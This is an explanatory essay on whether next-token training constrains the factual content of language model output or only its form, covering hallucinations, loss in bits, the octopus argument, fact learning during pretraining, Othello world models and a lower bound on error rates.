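# Whether next-token training constrains factual content or only linguistic form

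## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its training uses an enormous body of existing writing, much of it from the web, and scores the model on how much probability it gave to the words people actually wrote. These models produce fluent English, including fluent false statements, and researchers disagree about how far training discourages the false ones. One view is that prediction teaches a model the form of language and leaves the content largely to chance. Another is that a model can't predict text about the world well without learning a good deal about the world, so facts constrain its output much as grammar does.

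An answer that ChatGPT gave in May 2025 illustrates the disagreement. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked it for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It replied, in one well-formed sentence, that he had completed "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. Kalai finished in 2001, and the real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Researchers call a plausible false statement produced by a model a hallucination.

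The sentence is still partly accurate. The university is right, the year is off by one, and both titles concern online methods in machine learning, so some information about Kalai presumably did get from the training text into the answer. What in the training could have made the rest correct?

### How next-token training works

A model takes in and puts out text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, may reach it as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

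P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Any probability distribution over texts can be split this way, so writing one token at a time is not in itself a limitation. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time.

Next-token training adjusts a model to give high probability to each next token in a corpus, given the text before it. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model predicts a token, the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token, and an error signal travels back through the model and changes its parameters. Repeating this cycle lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token.

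Suppose the corpus contains the words "Kalai completed his dissertation in 2001". A half-trained model that has read as far as "in" gives a probability of 0.5 to 2002, 0.3 to 2001 and 0.2 to 2000. (These numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token.) The loss on that token is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If training raises the probability of 2001 to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.51. If the corpus instead misprints the year as 2002, the same half-trained model starts with a loss of 0.69, and training pushes it further towards the wrong year. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the printed token, so it doesn't distinguish a misprint from a correct date.

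This stage produces a base model. Developers then usually apply post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, people's preferences between answers, or results that a program can check. The ChatGPT model that wrote the sentence about the dissertation had been through both stages, so the error can't be attributed to next-token training alone. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, acknowledges that the later stages should ideally remove such errors but do not fully succeed.

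Decoding is the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. With the invented numbers above, always choosing the most likely token produces 2002 every time, while sampling in proportion to the probabilities produces 2001 in about three runs out of ten. The model, and whatever it has learned about Kalai, is the same in both cases.

### What "constrain" can mean

Someone who claims that training constrains factual content may be answering any of these questions:

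- Does the loss refer to truth?
- Does lowering the loss require learning facts?
- Can a fact change a given output once training is over?

The loss is computed only from the text and the model's probabilities, not from whether the text is true. If a corpus contained no falsehoods, the loss would reward true text only because the corpus contained no other kind. It would likewise reward false text in a corpus that contained it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, observes that dense propaganda can leave statistical traces as persistent as those of a literature built on measurement.

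The next-token loss doesn't refer to facts, but it doesn't refer to grammar either, so this alone doesn't show that training teaches only form. Kalai and colleagues use the sentence "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". A trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. In both sentences, the two words before the final pronoun are "out of", so the model must get that pronoun wrong at least half the time on the pair. A model that keeps track of the subject gets a lower loss. Training therefore favors pronoun agreement because people's writing has it, even though the objective doesn't specify it.

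Learning facts can also lower the loss. The names of capital cities recur all over the web, and a model that has them right predicts those pages better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely hallucinate about capitals, while base models do so at high rates about birthdays and other one-off details. Whether lowering the loss requires learning a fact therefore depends on the fact, and on how often and how regularly the corpus reflects it. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is command of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is use of language in the world, including facts and reasoning. They expect next-token training to produce formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, though they also stress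 how much ordinary and scientific knowledge people put into words, where a model can learn it.

Kalai's dissertation has a correct title that anyone can look up, but none of the three chatbots in the 2025 test searched the web, so they could not check a catalogue as they answered. The correct title could affect their answers only through training text by people who had it right. This is an inherited constraint, the influence that facts have on output because people corrected the training text against them. A web search would have supplied a live check, a current path by which a fact can change a system's output after training has ended. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, a guide for researchers, warns that a model's knowledge includes the errors and outdated information of its training data, up to a fixed cutoff.

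Confusing these questions leads to two bad arguments. One is that models learn only form because the training objective has no term for truth. This confuses what the loss measures with what lowers it. The other is that because a model has learned many facts, the facts will determine what it later produces, including facts that change after training.

### Coherence, in more than one sense

The word "coherence" refers to one property of well-made text, another of well-supported theories, and a third in work on model reliability. Because the first two share a name, coherence looks like a natural link between good prediction and truth.

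Textual coherence is smooth continuation, in which each sentence follows naturally from the last. Next-token training rewards it fairly directly, because most of the corpus is coherent. The invented dissertation title is coherent too. Reynolds points out that the pressures that produce smooth, well-formed text can also produce a plausible citation that matches no catalogue entry.

Evidential coherence is mutual support among statements, so that each makes the others more probable. The other two chatbots that Kalai and colleagues tried, DeepSeek and Llama, placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007, respectively. Each of the three answers reads well alone, but they contradict one another, so a reader could tell without a catalogue that at least two are wrong. If all three had agreed, that would have been some evidence that they were right, but how much would depend on how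 they came to agree. Reynolds takes from the philosophy of testimony the point that agreement among sufficiently independent witnesses confirms more than agreement inherited from a common source.

Sample agreement means that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though he was born in autumn. Such disagreement is a useful warning, and the 2026 paper builds a procedure on it. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent, and the system declines to answer if they are not. Over 4,326 factual questions, this reduced wrong answers for all four models tested, but it also withheld some right ones. But a model can also repeat an error consistently. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2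 or 3 each time, though there is only one. Any two runs that both gave 2 would have agreed on a wrong answer. In the invented example above, decoding that always takes the most likely token would write 2002 every time, so the samples would agree completely on a false date.

Separating the senses of coherence makes it easier to see the flaw in a quick argument for optimism: training rewards coherence, coherence is evidence of truth, so training rewards truth. No single sense has yet been shown to make both premises true. The first is plausible for textual coherence, but the second is most plausible for evidential coherence.

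### The octopus on the cable

A more radical doubt is whether the words of a text-trained system are about anything. If they are not, there seems to be no factual content for training to constrain. The best-known statement of this doubt is Bender and Koller's (2020) *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and the intents, outside language, that speakers use those forms to convey. They take understanding an expression to be recovering the intent from it.

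In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He has never seen either island and knows no English, but he is very good at statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. He manages small talk, which requires little more than coherent text. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and cannot build the catapult, so he repeats a reply B used to give to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she begs for help making a weapon out of some sticks, but O cannot help her.

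Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only on form, and they take meaning to be a relation between form and things outside language. Because the forms don't contain those outside things, they argue, a learner that has only forms lacks the signal it needs to learn the relation. More data of the same kind won't help, however long O listens. In a cleaner example, they imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no record of what any program does, and then asking it to run a program.

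Bender and Koller grant one objection to the Java case. Public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, so a learner equipped to recognise them would have some access to what programs do. This may concede more than they intend, because a unit test is itself just text, and people often describe a situation and its outcome in ordinary prose. The bear example is also weaker than it looks. People write about fending off animals, and a system that generalised from such writing could send A usable advice with no more experience of bears than O has. Bender and Koller answer that people keep forming new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply, which is a good answer if O can only memorise.

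Philosophers have also challenged the premise that form lacks the tie to the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus argument is most persuasive to those who think a representation can be about the world only through causal or informational links to it. Perhaps it is enough instead for the relations among words to mirror the relations among things closely. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence of such a correspondence: the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words map onto the corresponding lists in vision models well enough to retrieve visual concepts from the text side. This kind of correspondence might help O understand the word "coconut", but he could not use it to find out whether A's catapult worked.

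Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, keep the causal link and locate it in the history of the text. In their example, ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student called Luke sends the same words in a message. The ants' pattern refers to nobody, but Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result. Even if Luke's only belief about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence he once read, and that belief is true of Gödel, his "Peano" still refers to Peano, because a chain of use in Luke's community connects the word to him. This view is externalism about reference, associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. It holds that a speaker can refer to a thing without being acquainted with it or having correct beliefs about it.

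The words in a model's training text have such histories. So the complaint that models have only form doesn't settle the matter, since Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant way, which may require something like an intention to use words as others do. Others remain unpersuaded, as the title of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) shows.

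The reply is also too narrow to refute the octopus argument. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words refer, which is one part of that relation. Both could be right, because the word "coconut" that O sends down the cable could refer to coconuts even if O never learns what it refers to.

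Neither side's conclusion about meaning shows that a sentence is accurate. Luke's sentence about Peano is false, and Mandelkern and Linzen need it to be meaningful because Luke could not be wrong about Peano without referring to him. They allow that a model may know nothing about a domain and still refer to things in it. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker means to convey with the truth about the world, since speakers make mistakes and tell lies. If the externalists are right, ChatGPT's sentence about the dissertation is a false statement about Kalai. If Bender and Koller are right, the reader supplies the sentence's meaning. In both cases the reader ends up with the wrong title, and a library search for it fails.

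Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, a counterpart to the octopus. He has been isolated from birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a text screen. They think his words refer. Reynolds accepts that for the sake of argument and compares the two cases. Whether or not their words refer, a fact that never enters the text the octopus and Izzy receive cannot alter what they send.

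## Working out which facts the training loss rewards

Learning a fact that appears in the training text can lower the loss, but some regularities lower it billions of times more than others. These differences are easiest to see when the loss is measured in bits, which means using logarithms to base 2 instead of the natural logarithms in the example of Kalai's graduation year. The loss on a token is one bit when the model gave that token a probability of one half.

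### The price of a fact in bits

Suppose a text reads "Her birthday is" and then names a day, and each day of the year is a single token. A model with no information about her can do no better than give each of the 365 days the same probability. Its loss on that token is then log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, whichever day the text names. A model that has learned the date has almost no loss there, so knowing the birthday lowers the loss by about 8.5 bits each time a text mentions it.

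Because the loss is an average, the reward also depends on how often the fact comes up:

saving per token = bits saved at each occurrence × number of occurrences ÷ number of tokens in the corpus

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume a corpus of one trillion tokens. The capital city and the birthday have the same loss per occurrence so that they differ only in frequency.

| Regularity | Bits saved each time | Occurrences | Saving per token (bits) |
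|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday that appears once | 8.5 | 1 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| A birthday that appears 1,000 times | 8.5 | 1,000 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A capital city that appears a million times | 8.5 | 1,000,000 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A grammatical pattern at every twentieth token | 1 | 50 billion | 0.05 |

The grammatical pattern reduces total training loss about six billion times as much as the birthday that appears once, although it saves far less at any single token. Facts can still matter as a class. A hundred million facts that each appeared a hundred times, saving 8.5 bits per appearance, would together save 0.085 bits per token across the training data, which is more than the grammatical pattern saves. But a model has to learn them one at a time, and each contributes very little.

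Real facts are often partly guessable, which reduces the number of bits needed to specify them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, assuming it falls somewhere in a range of roughly 500 years. A model that can tell from the name that the institution is modern would need fewer. Researchers who want facts with an exact bit count invent them. In one standard set-up, used in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), each made-up person has randomly chosen attributes that total about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

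### A common falsehood earns the same reward

As with the misprinted year, the saving would be just as large if every text gave the wrong day. Where texts disagree, the loss favours whatever split the corpus contains. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question give the same false answer and 30% give the true one. If the model gives the false answer a probability of q and the true answer the rest, its average loss on that token is

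−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when the model gives the falsehood a probability of q = 0.7. If the model gave the true answer a probability of 90%, the loss would be 2.37 bits, and further training would push the model back towards the falsehood.

The calculation assumes that nothing in the earlier text separates the two groups, which is often untrue. Suppose a third of these texts are reference works, which give the false answer 10% of the time, and the rest are forum posts, which always give it. The overall share is still 70%, but a model that can recognise a reference work has an average loss of only about 0.16 bits. The loss therefore rewards learning which sources tend to give which answer. Such a model will give the true answer a probability of 90% in a passage that reads like an encyclopedia, even if it has no way to work out which answer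 is right.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a theoretical result linking low next-token loss to output that is hard to tell apart from the training distribution. If that distribution contains a popular error, a good imitation contains it too. Truths might still be easier to learn than errors because they are more consistent with one another, and experiments on contradictory corpora test that possibility directly.

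A model can also learn to give false answers from a corpus that contains none. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) imagine a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". Both sentences are true, but a model may learn to put "red" after "shoes are" and ignore the brand. If it always gives "red" a probability of 1,000 in 1,001, its loss is about 10 bits whenever Brand B comes up, but only about 0.011 bits per shoe sentence on average. Learning the exception can save at most that 0.011 bits. The objective still favours the correct answer here, unlike in the 70% case, but only slightly.

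Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of interference gives true answers low probabilities and popular wrong answers high ones. They tested base models on PopQA, a set of factual questions mostly about obscure subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered 16.3% correctly. When the researchers used a search that returns several likely answers, at least one was correct for 37.1% of the questions. For Meta's Llama3-8B, the figures were 23.7% and 48.7%. The gap suggests that the models have learned some facts that they don't rank first, though a list of guesses will sometimes include the right answer by luck, especially when only a few answers are plausible.

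The same experiments compared two remedies. Continued next-token training on the correct facts raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 38.5%, and a method that also made the model's most probable wrong answers less likely raised it to 48.6%. On Llama3-8B, continued training alone reduced accuracy to 13.4%, while the combined method brought it to 50.2%. The combined method's better results on both models support the idea that high-probability wrong answers interfere with correct ones. But continued training alone helped one model and hurt the other, so the settings of a particular training run may matter as much as the mechanism.

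### How many exposures a fact needs

An average over a trillion tokens understates the immediate effect of one example. When the model trains on the text with the birthday, its loss on that token is the full 8.5 bits, and the resulting update moves its parameters towards predicting the right date. The average matters because the model then trains on so much other text, which moves the parameters again.

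In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of OLMo, a model whose data and intermediate versions are public, and added passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical words or in paraphrase. After each appearance, the model gave the relevant phrases a higher probability, which then fell as training continued on other text.

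Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached a similar level. With paraphrases, the model improved almost as much on a reworded sentence as on the original wording. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo also gained more from each appearance of a fact than the 1-billion-parameter version. But a version already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per appearance than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data learn more facts mainly because they are exposed to more facts more often.

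The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on the model and the test. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the training text of models with 360 million parameters and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. That agrees with earlier work on wholly synthetic data, which reached near-perfect recall at 1,000 exposures. But these models are small, and Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gained more from each exposure, so 1,000 isn't a fixed requirement.

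Frequency also predicts recall outside these controlled settings. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong relationship between how often a fact occurs in the corpus and whether the model recalls it, which appeared early in training and grew stronger. But *LMEnt* (2025), which traces mentions of people, places and other entities through the training text, found that models both learned and forgot facts throughout training, and that frequency alone did not determine which. When a fact first appears may also matter, as may the names and descriptions that texts use for its subject. The model could therefore be somewhat more or less likely to recall the birthday in the table than its count suggests, but it is unlikely to recall a fact mentioned only once. Kalai and colleagues use such facts to derive their lower bound on errors.

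### Form first, then facts in order of frequency

If training captures the most valuable regularities first, a model should learn grammar before it learns facts. *Probing Across Time* (2021) tested RoBERTa, an early language model, at successive points in training and found that it picked up linguistic information quickly and factual knowledge more slowly. RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, so this evidence comes from a method closely related to next-token training but not identical to it.

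Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, explain why models learn syntax before facts by treating prediction as compression. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so lowering the loss is the same as shortening the compressed corpus. A small model shortens it most by capturing syntax, which recurs in every sentence. Larger models can also capture widely shared facts, and still larger ones can capture rarer facts.

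They also work out how fast each part improves in an idealised corpus, where a grammar of fixed size dresses up facts drawn from an ever-growing stock. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss above the unavoidable minimum is at most about

C_knw / N^(1−α) + C_syn / N

Here N is the amount of training text, the two C's are constants for knowledge and syntax, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the stock contains more rare facts. If α is 0.5, using 100 times as much text shrinks the syntax term by a factor of 100 but the knowledge term by only a factor of 10. The result depends on a deliberately simple model of text in which syntax and knowledge are cleanly separated, unlike in real writing.

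Pan and colleagues also trained models of several sizes on invented biographies, with some people appearing far more often than others. Each model failed to learn facts about people who appeared less often than a certain threshold, and larger models had lower thresholds. A small model could fail to learn a fact that appeared many times in its training data, because using its limited capacity for something more common reduced the training loss more.

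*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what a model does before it has learned the individual facts. The researchers also used invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city, and tested the model on sentences it had not seen. They compared its loss with that of an ideal model that predicts from how common each answer is, without any information about particular people. For a birthday, that ideal loss is the 8.5 bits.

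Their models reached this level quickly and then plateaued. During the plateau, a model could put a date where a date belonged and a city where a city belonged, but it could not match them to people. It started to learn those matches only later. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The plateau ended sooner when a few people appeared very often, although the model then took longer to learn about everybody else.

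Part of the delay came from the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses at each step. While these were still forming, the error signal from a wrong date didn't reach the tokens of the person's name efficiently. When the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. A model can therefore be slow to learn a fact even when learning it would reduce the training loss.

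As soon as the models began to recall facts about particular people, their predictions about people absent from the training data became overconfident. Before that, their predictions of such a person's birthday had been suitably spread across possible dates. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged the models' recall of facts about the old ones.

### How many facts fit

Storing a fact also uses some of a model's capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. A birthday therefore takes up the equivalent of about four parameters at the higher rate and nine at the lower. At the higher rate, a model with a billion parameters could store the facts about roughly 42 million of the invented people, at 47.6 bits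 each, if it stored nothing else. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-type models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, but it counts everything a model retains about a particular dataset beyond the general patterns, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

Real models have other things to store. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system then compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference with library databases. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

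quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because the two logarithms add, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and for 74–94% within single families of models, though each family had only three to six members. S is also only a stand-in for how much text on a topic the developers actually used.

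The smallest models produced references in the right format but with invented contents. They had learned the format, which every bibliography repeats, but hardly any specific citations.

Li's study suggests that better training methods won't remove the limit. He asked models 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer small models catch up with older large ones on reasoning tests, but on these factual questions Li found no statistically clear improvement over time across 100 models with known release dates. A small model can learn a better procedure for arithmetic, but it can't use a procedure to work out the year a student contest began.

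Li works at a company, Pine AI, and published the study alone. He also removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours his conclusion about size by making accuracy rise more neatly with size than it otherwise would. It is less clear that this filter affects the comparison over time.

### Facts that models learn in only one direction

Someone who knows that Kalai wrote a certain dissertation can recall the title from the name or the name from the title. Text, however, presents the two in a particular order. If every page in a corpus gives the name first, training rewards a model for predicting the title from the name but never for predicting the name from the title.

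In principle one order should be enough, because the probability of a pair splits in either direction:

P(name, title) = P(name) × P(title | name) = P(title) × P(name | title)

A model that had learned the whole joint distribution could predict a name from a title as easily as a title from a name. Next-token training fits only the prediction that matches the order of the text, and the parameters that produce a title after a name don't automatically produce the name after the title. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

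*The Factorization Curse*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, traces the failure to this mismatch and tests it on WikiReversal, a set of tasks built from networks of Wikipedia facts. Larger models, training on reversed tokens, and simply letting the model attend to text on both sides all failed to solve it. Training objectives that don't depend on one fixed token order reduced it substantially. The experiments resemble fine-tuning an existing model on specialised documents, so they don't show how often the problem affects famous facts. A large corpus is likely to give those in both orders, though a rare fact may well appear in only one.

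Besides affecting retrieval, the reversal failure means that the loss in the table is for predicting one string from the string before it. A corpus that mentions the birthday in the form "Her birthday is 3 July" rewards a model for completing that sentence, but the model may still be unable to answer who was born on 3 July.

### When prediction requires a hidden state

So far each fact has been a separate item for the model to store. But some text depends on a situation that it never fully describes and that keeps affecting what comes next. Modelling that situation can lower the loss on many tokens.

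The best-known example uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares the players chose, so a model needs to work out the colours on the board to predict which moves could come next.

Suppose that 40 squares are empty, 10 of them are legal moves, and the players choose among those at random. (These figures are illustrative too.) A model that tracks only which squares are empty has a loss of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, on the next move. One that also tracks the colours has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Tracking the colours therefore lowers the loss by 2 bits, and something similar applies at most moves of every game in the corpus. That is a very large reduction by the standards of the table.

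In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read some property from a model's internal activity, and these could recover the contents of the squares. When the researchers altered the internal activity to change a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the probes' success, because a probe might find information that the model never uses.

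In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the test to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout with very similar internal features, and that matching these features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate. This makes it less likely that the original finding was specific to one architecture.

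It is still a little surprising that a model represents the whole board, because different board positions can allow the same legal moves, and a model that only had to predict the next move wouldn't need to tell them apart. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* offers two explanations. Training scores the predictions throughout a text, and the error signal from a later token can reach the computation at an earlier one, so a feature may form at the earlier token because it helps predict later ones. The model may also reuse mechanisms it developed for another place in the text. The explanation held up in tests on Othello-GPT, small language models and Google's Gemma 2.

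Othello is simpler than the world. It has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the moves determine the board exactly. Every transcript contains every move and no false reports, so matching the text amounts to matching the board. A short story in which somebody puts a key in a drawer has some of these features, since the text determines where the key should be later. But in a newspaper's account of a football match, the text before the score usually doesn't determine it.

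Even when the relevant facts are available, a model may rely on crude heuristics instead. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied how models learn to compare two entities and found three phases of learning. Its controlled experiments showed that the mix of training data determines which phases appear and when. The same phases occurred in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The paper links the data statistics to how models learn heuristics, so a correct comparison isn't by itself good evidence that a model represents the facts behind it.

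*I Predict Therefore I Am* (ICLR 2026) gives a more general account of what prediction can recover. It assumes that hidden concepts, each with a limited set of values, generate the text. Under certain conditions, it shows, a next-token predictor's representations approximate the logarithms of the concepts' posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities of each combination of their values given the text so far. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so the posterior assigns all its probability to that board. When a text is consistent with several situations, even a perfect predictor can only assign a probability to each.

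### What the text leaves out

Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, a paper from May 2026, states when this is good enough. Call the text so far X≤t, the next token Xt+1, and the circumstances outside the text Zt. These circumstances include the facts of the case and the writer's beliefs and aims. Next-token prediction is a useful guide to the actual situation when

I(Xt+1 ; Zt | X≤t) ≈ 0

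The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that the circumstances would add about the next token for someone who already had the text. If it is close to zero, the text already contains nearly everything relevant to the next token. In Othello, the board position adds nothing for an ideal reader of the moves, because the moves determine the position.

Corielli illustrates what happens otherwise with a source that has two hidden modes. One alternates strictly between 0 and 1, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the source is tossing coins but happens to produce 010101, and this text makes the alternating mode 90% probable. An ideal predictor then gives the next alternation a probability of 95%, since it is certain in one mode and has an even chance in the other. The true probability is 50%. The entropy, or average uncertainty, of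 the predictor's forecast is 0.29 bits, while that of a fair coin toss is 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap, and because the predictor is already ideal, more data or parameters would not close it.

He calls the result "false authority", which is harsh for a sound forecast. Over all the strings that warrant the same 90%, the alternation follows 95% of the time. The forecast misleads in the particular case because the text doesn't show which mode the source is in. Accuracy over all the strings is little help to someone who needs to know about the particular case, such as a patient whose symptoms usually mean something harmless.

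The condition also concerns the prediction of text, so meeting it doesn't guarantee truth. If every writer repeats the same misconception, somebody who knows the real answer can predict the next word no better than somebody who has only the text. The circumstances add nothing to the prediction on this question, so the condition holds, yet the ideal predictor gives the wrong answer with complete confidence.

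Models get rare facts wrong for a different reason. If the few texts that mention a woman's birthday all give the right day, an ideal predictor needs only her name, not the circumstances, to predict the date. An actual model misses the date because it learned too little from a single mention, and a larger model or more mentions could fix this.

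## Estimating how many factual errors a well-trained model makes

A model that has seen a birthday only once may well get it wrong. In their September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum for how often a model will produce falsehoods. They assume the most favourable case, in which the model is fitted to a corpus with no false statements.

A model can avoid factual errors by always outputting "I don't know", by reciting random documents from an error-free training corpus, or by assigning probabilities that exactly match the true distribution of text. But the first two methods predict new text badly, and the third would need an impractical amount of data. The proof therefore has to connect errors to something that a low loss requires.

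### From classifying statements to producing them

The central idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Let X be the set of plausible texts, which divides into the valid texts V and the errors E, and let |V| and |E| be the number of texts in each. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the distribution that the corpus comes from, and p̂(x) the probability that the trained model gives it. The corpus is error-free, so p gives E no probability at all. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

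err = p̂(E)

Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly from E. Anyone who has the model can take this test by calling a text valid when p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of items this rule gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

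The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts above the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their total probability in the true distribution.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Half of the test consists of errors, all weighted equally, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model produces an error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, the error is classified as valid. That adds 1/(2|E|) to the classification error and more than 1/|E| to the generation error, which is at least twice as much.

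The rule also misclassifies valid texts that fall below the threshold. If these texts make up 30% of p, they add 15 percentage points to the classification error. When δ is small, the model also puts about 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a small part of this, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each one below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least 30% − |V|/|E| − δ, must be on errors.

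A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, and an uninformed model gives each date a probability of 1/365. No date exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. A is empty, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

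The bound is informative only when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. A true-or-false question has one of each, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Why a low loss brings calibration

The inequality would also be empty if δ were large, so the argument needs a reason to expect a small one. Suppose the texts in A make up 25% of the true distribution, but the model gives them a total probability of 30%. Multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss L (in natural logarithms) is

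dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A) = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05

The slope is positive, so decreasing s slightly would lower the loss. Adjusting s stops lowering the loss only when the two totals match. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make roughly this one adjustment, δ must be close to zero.

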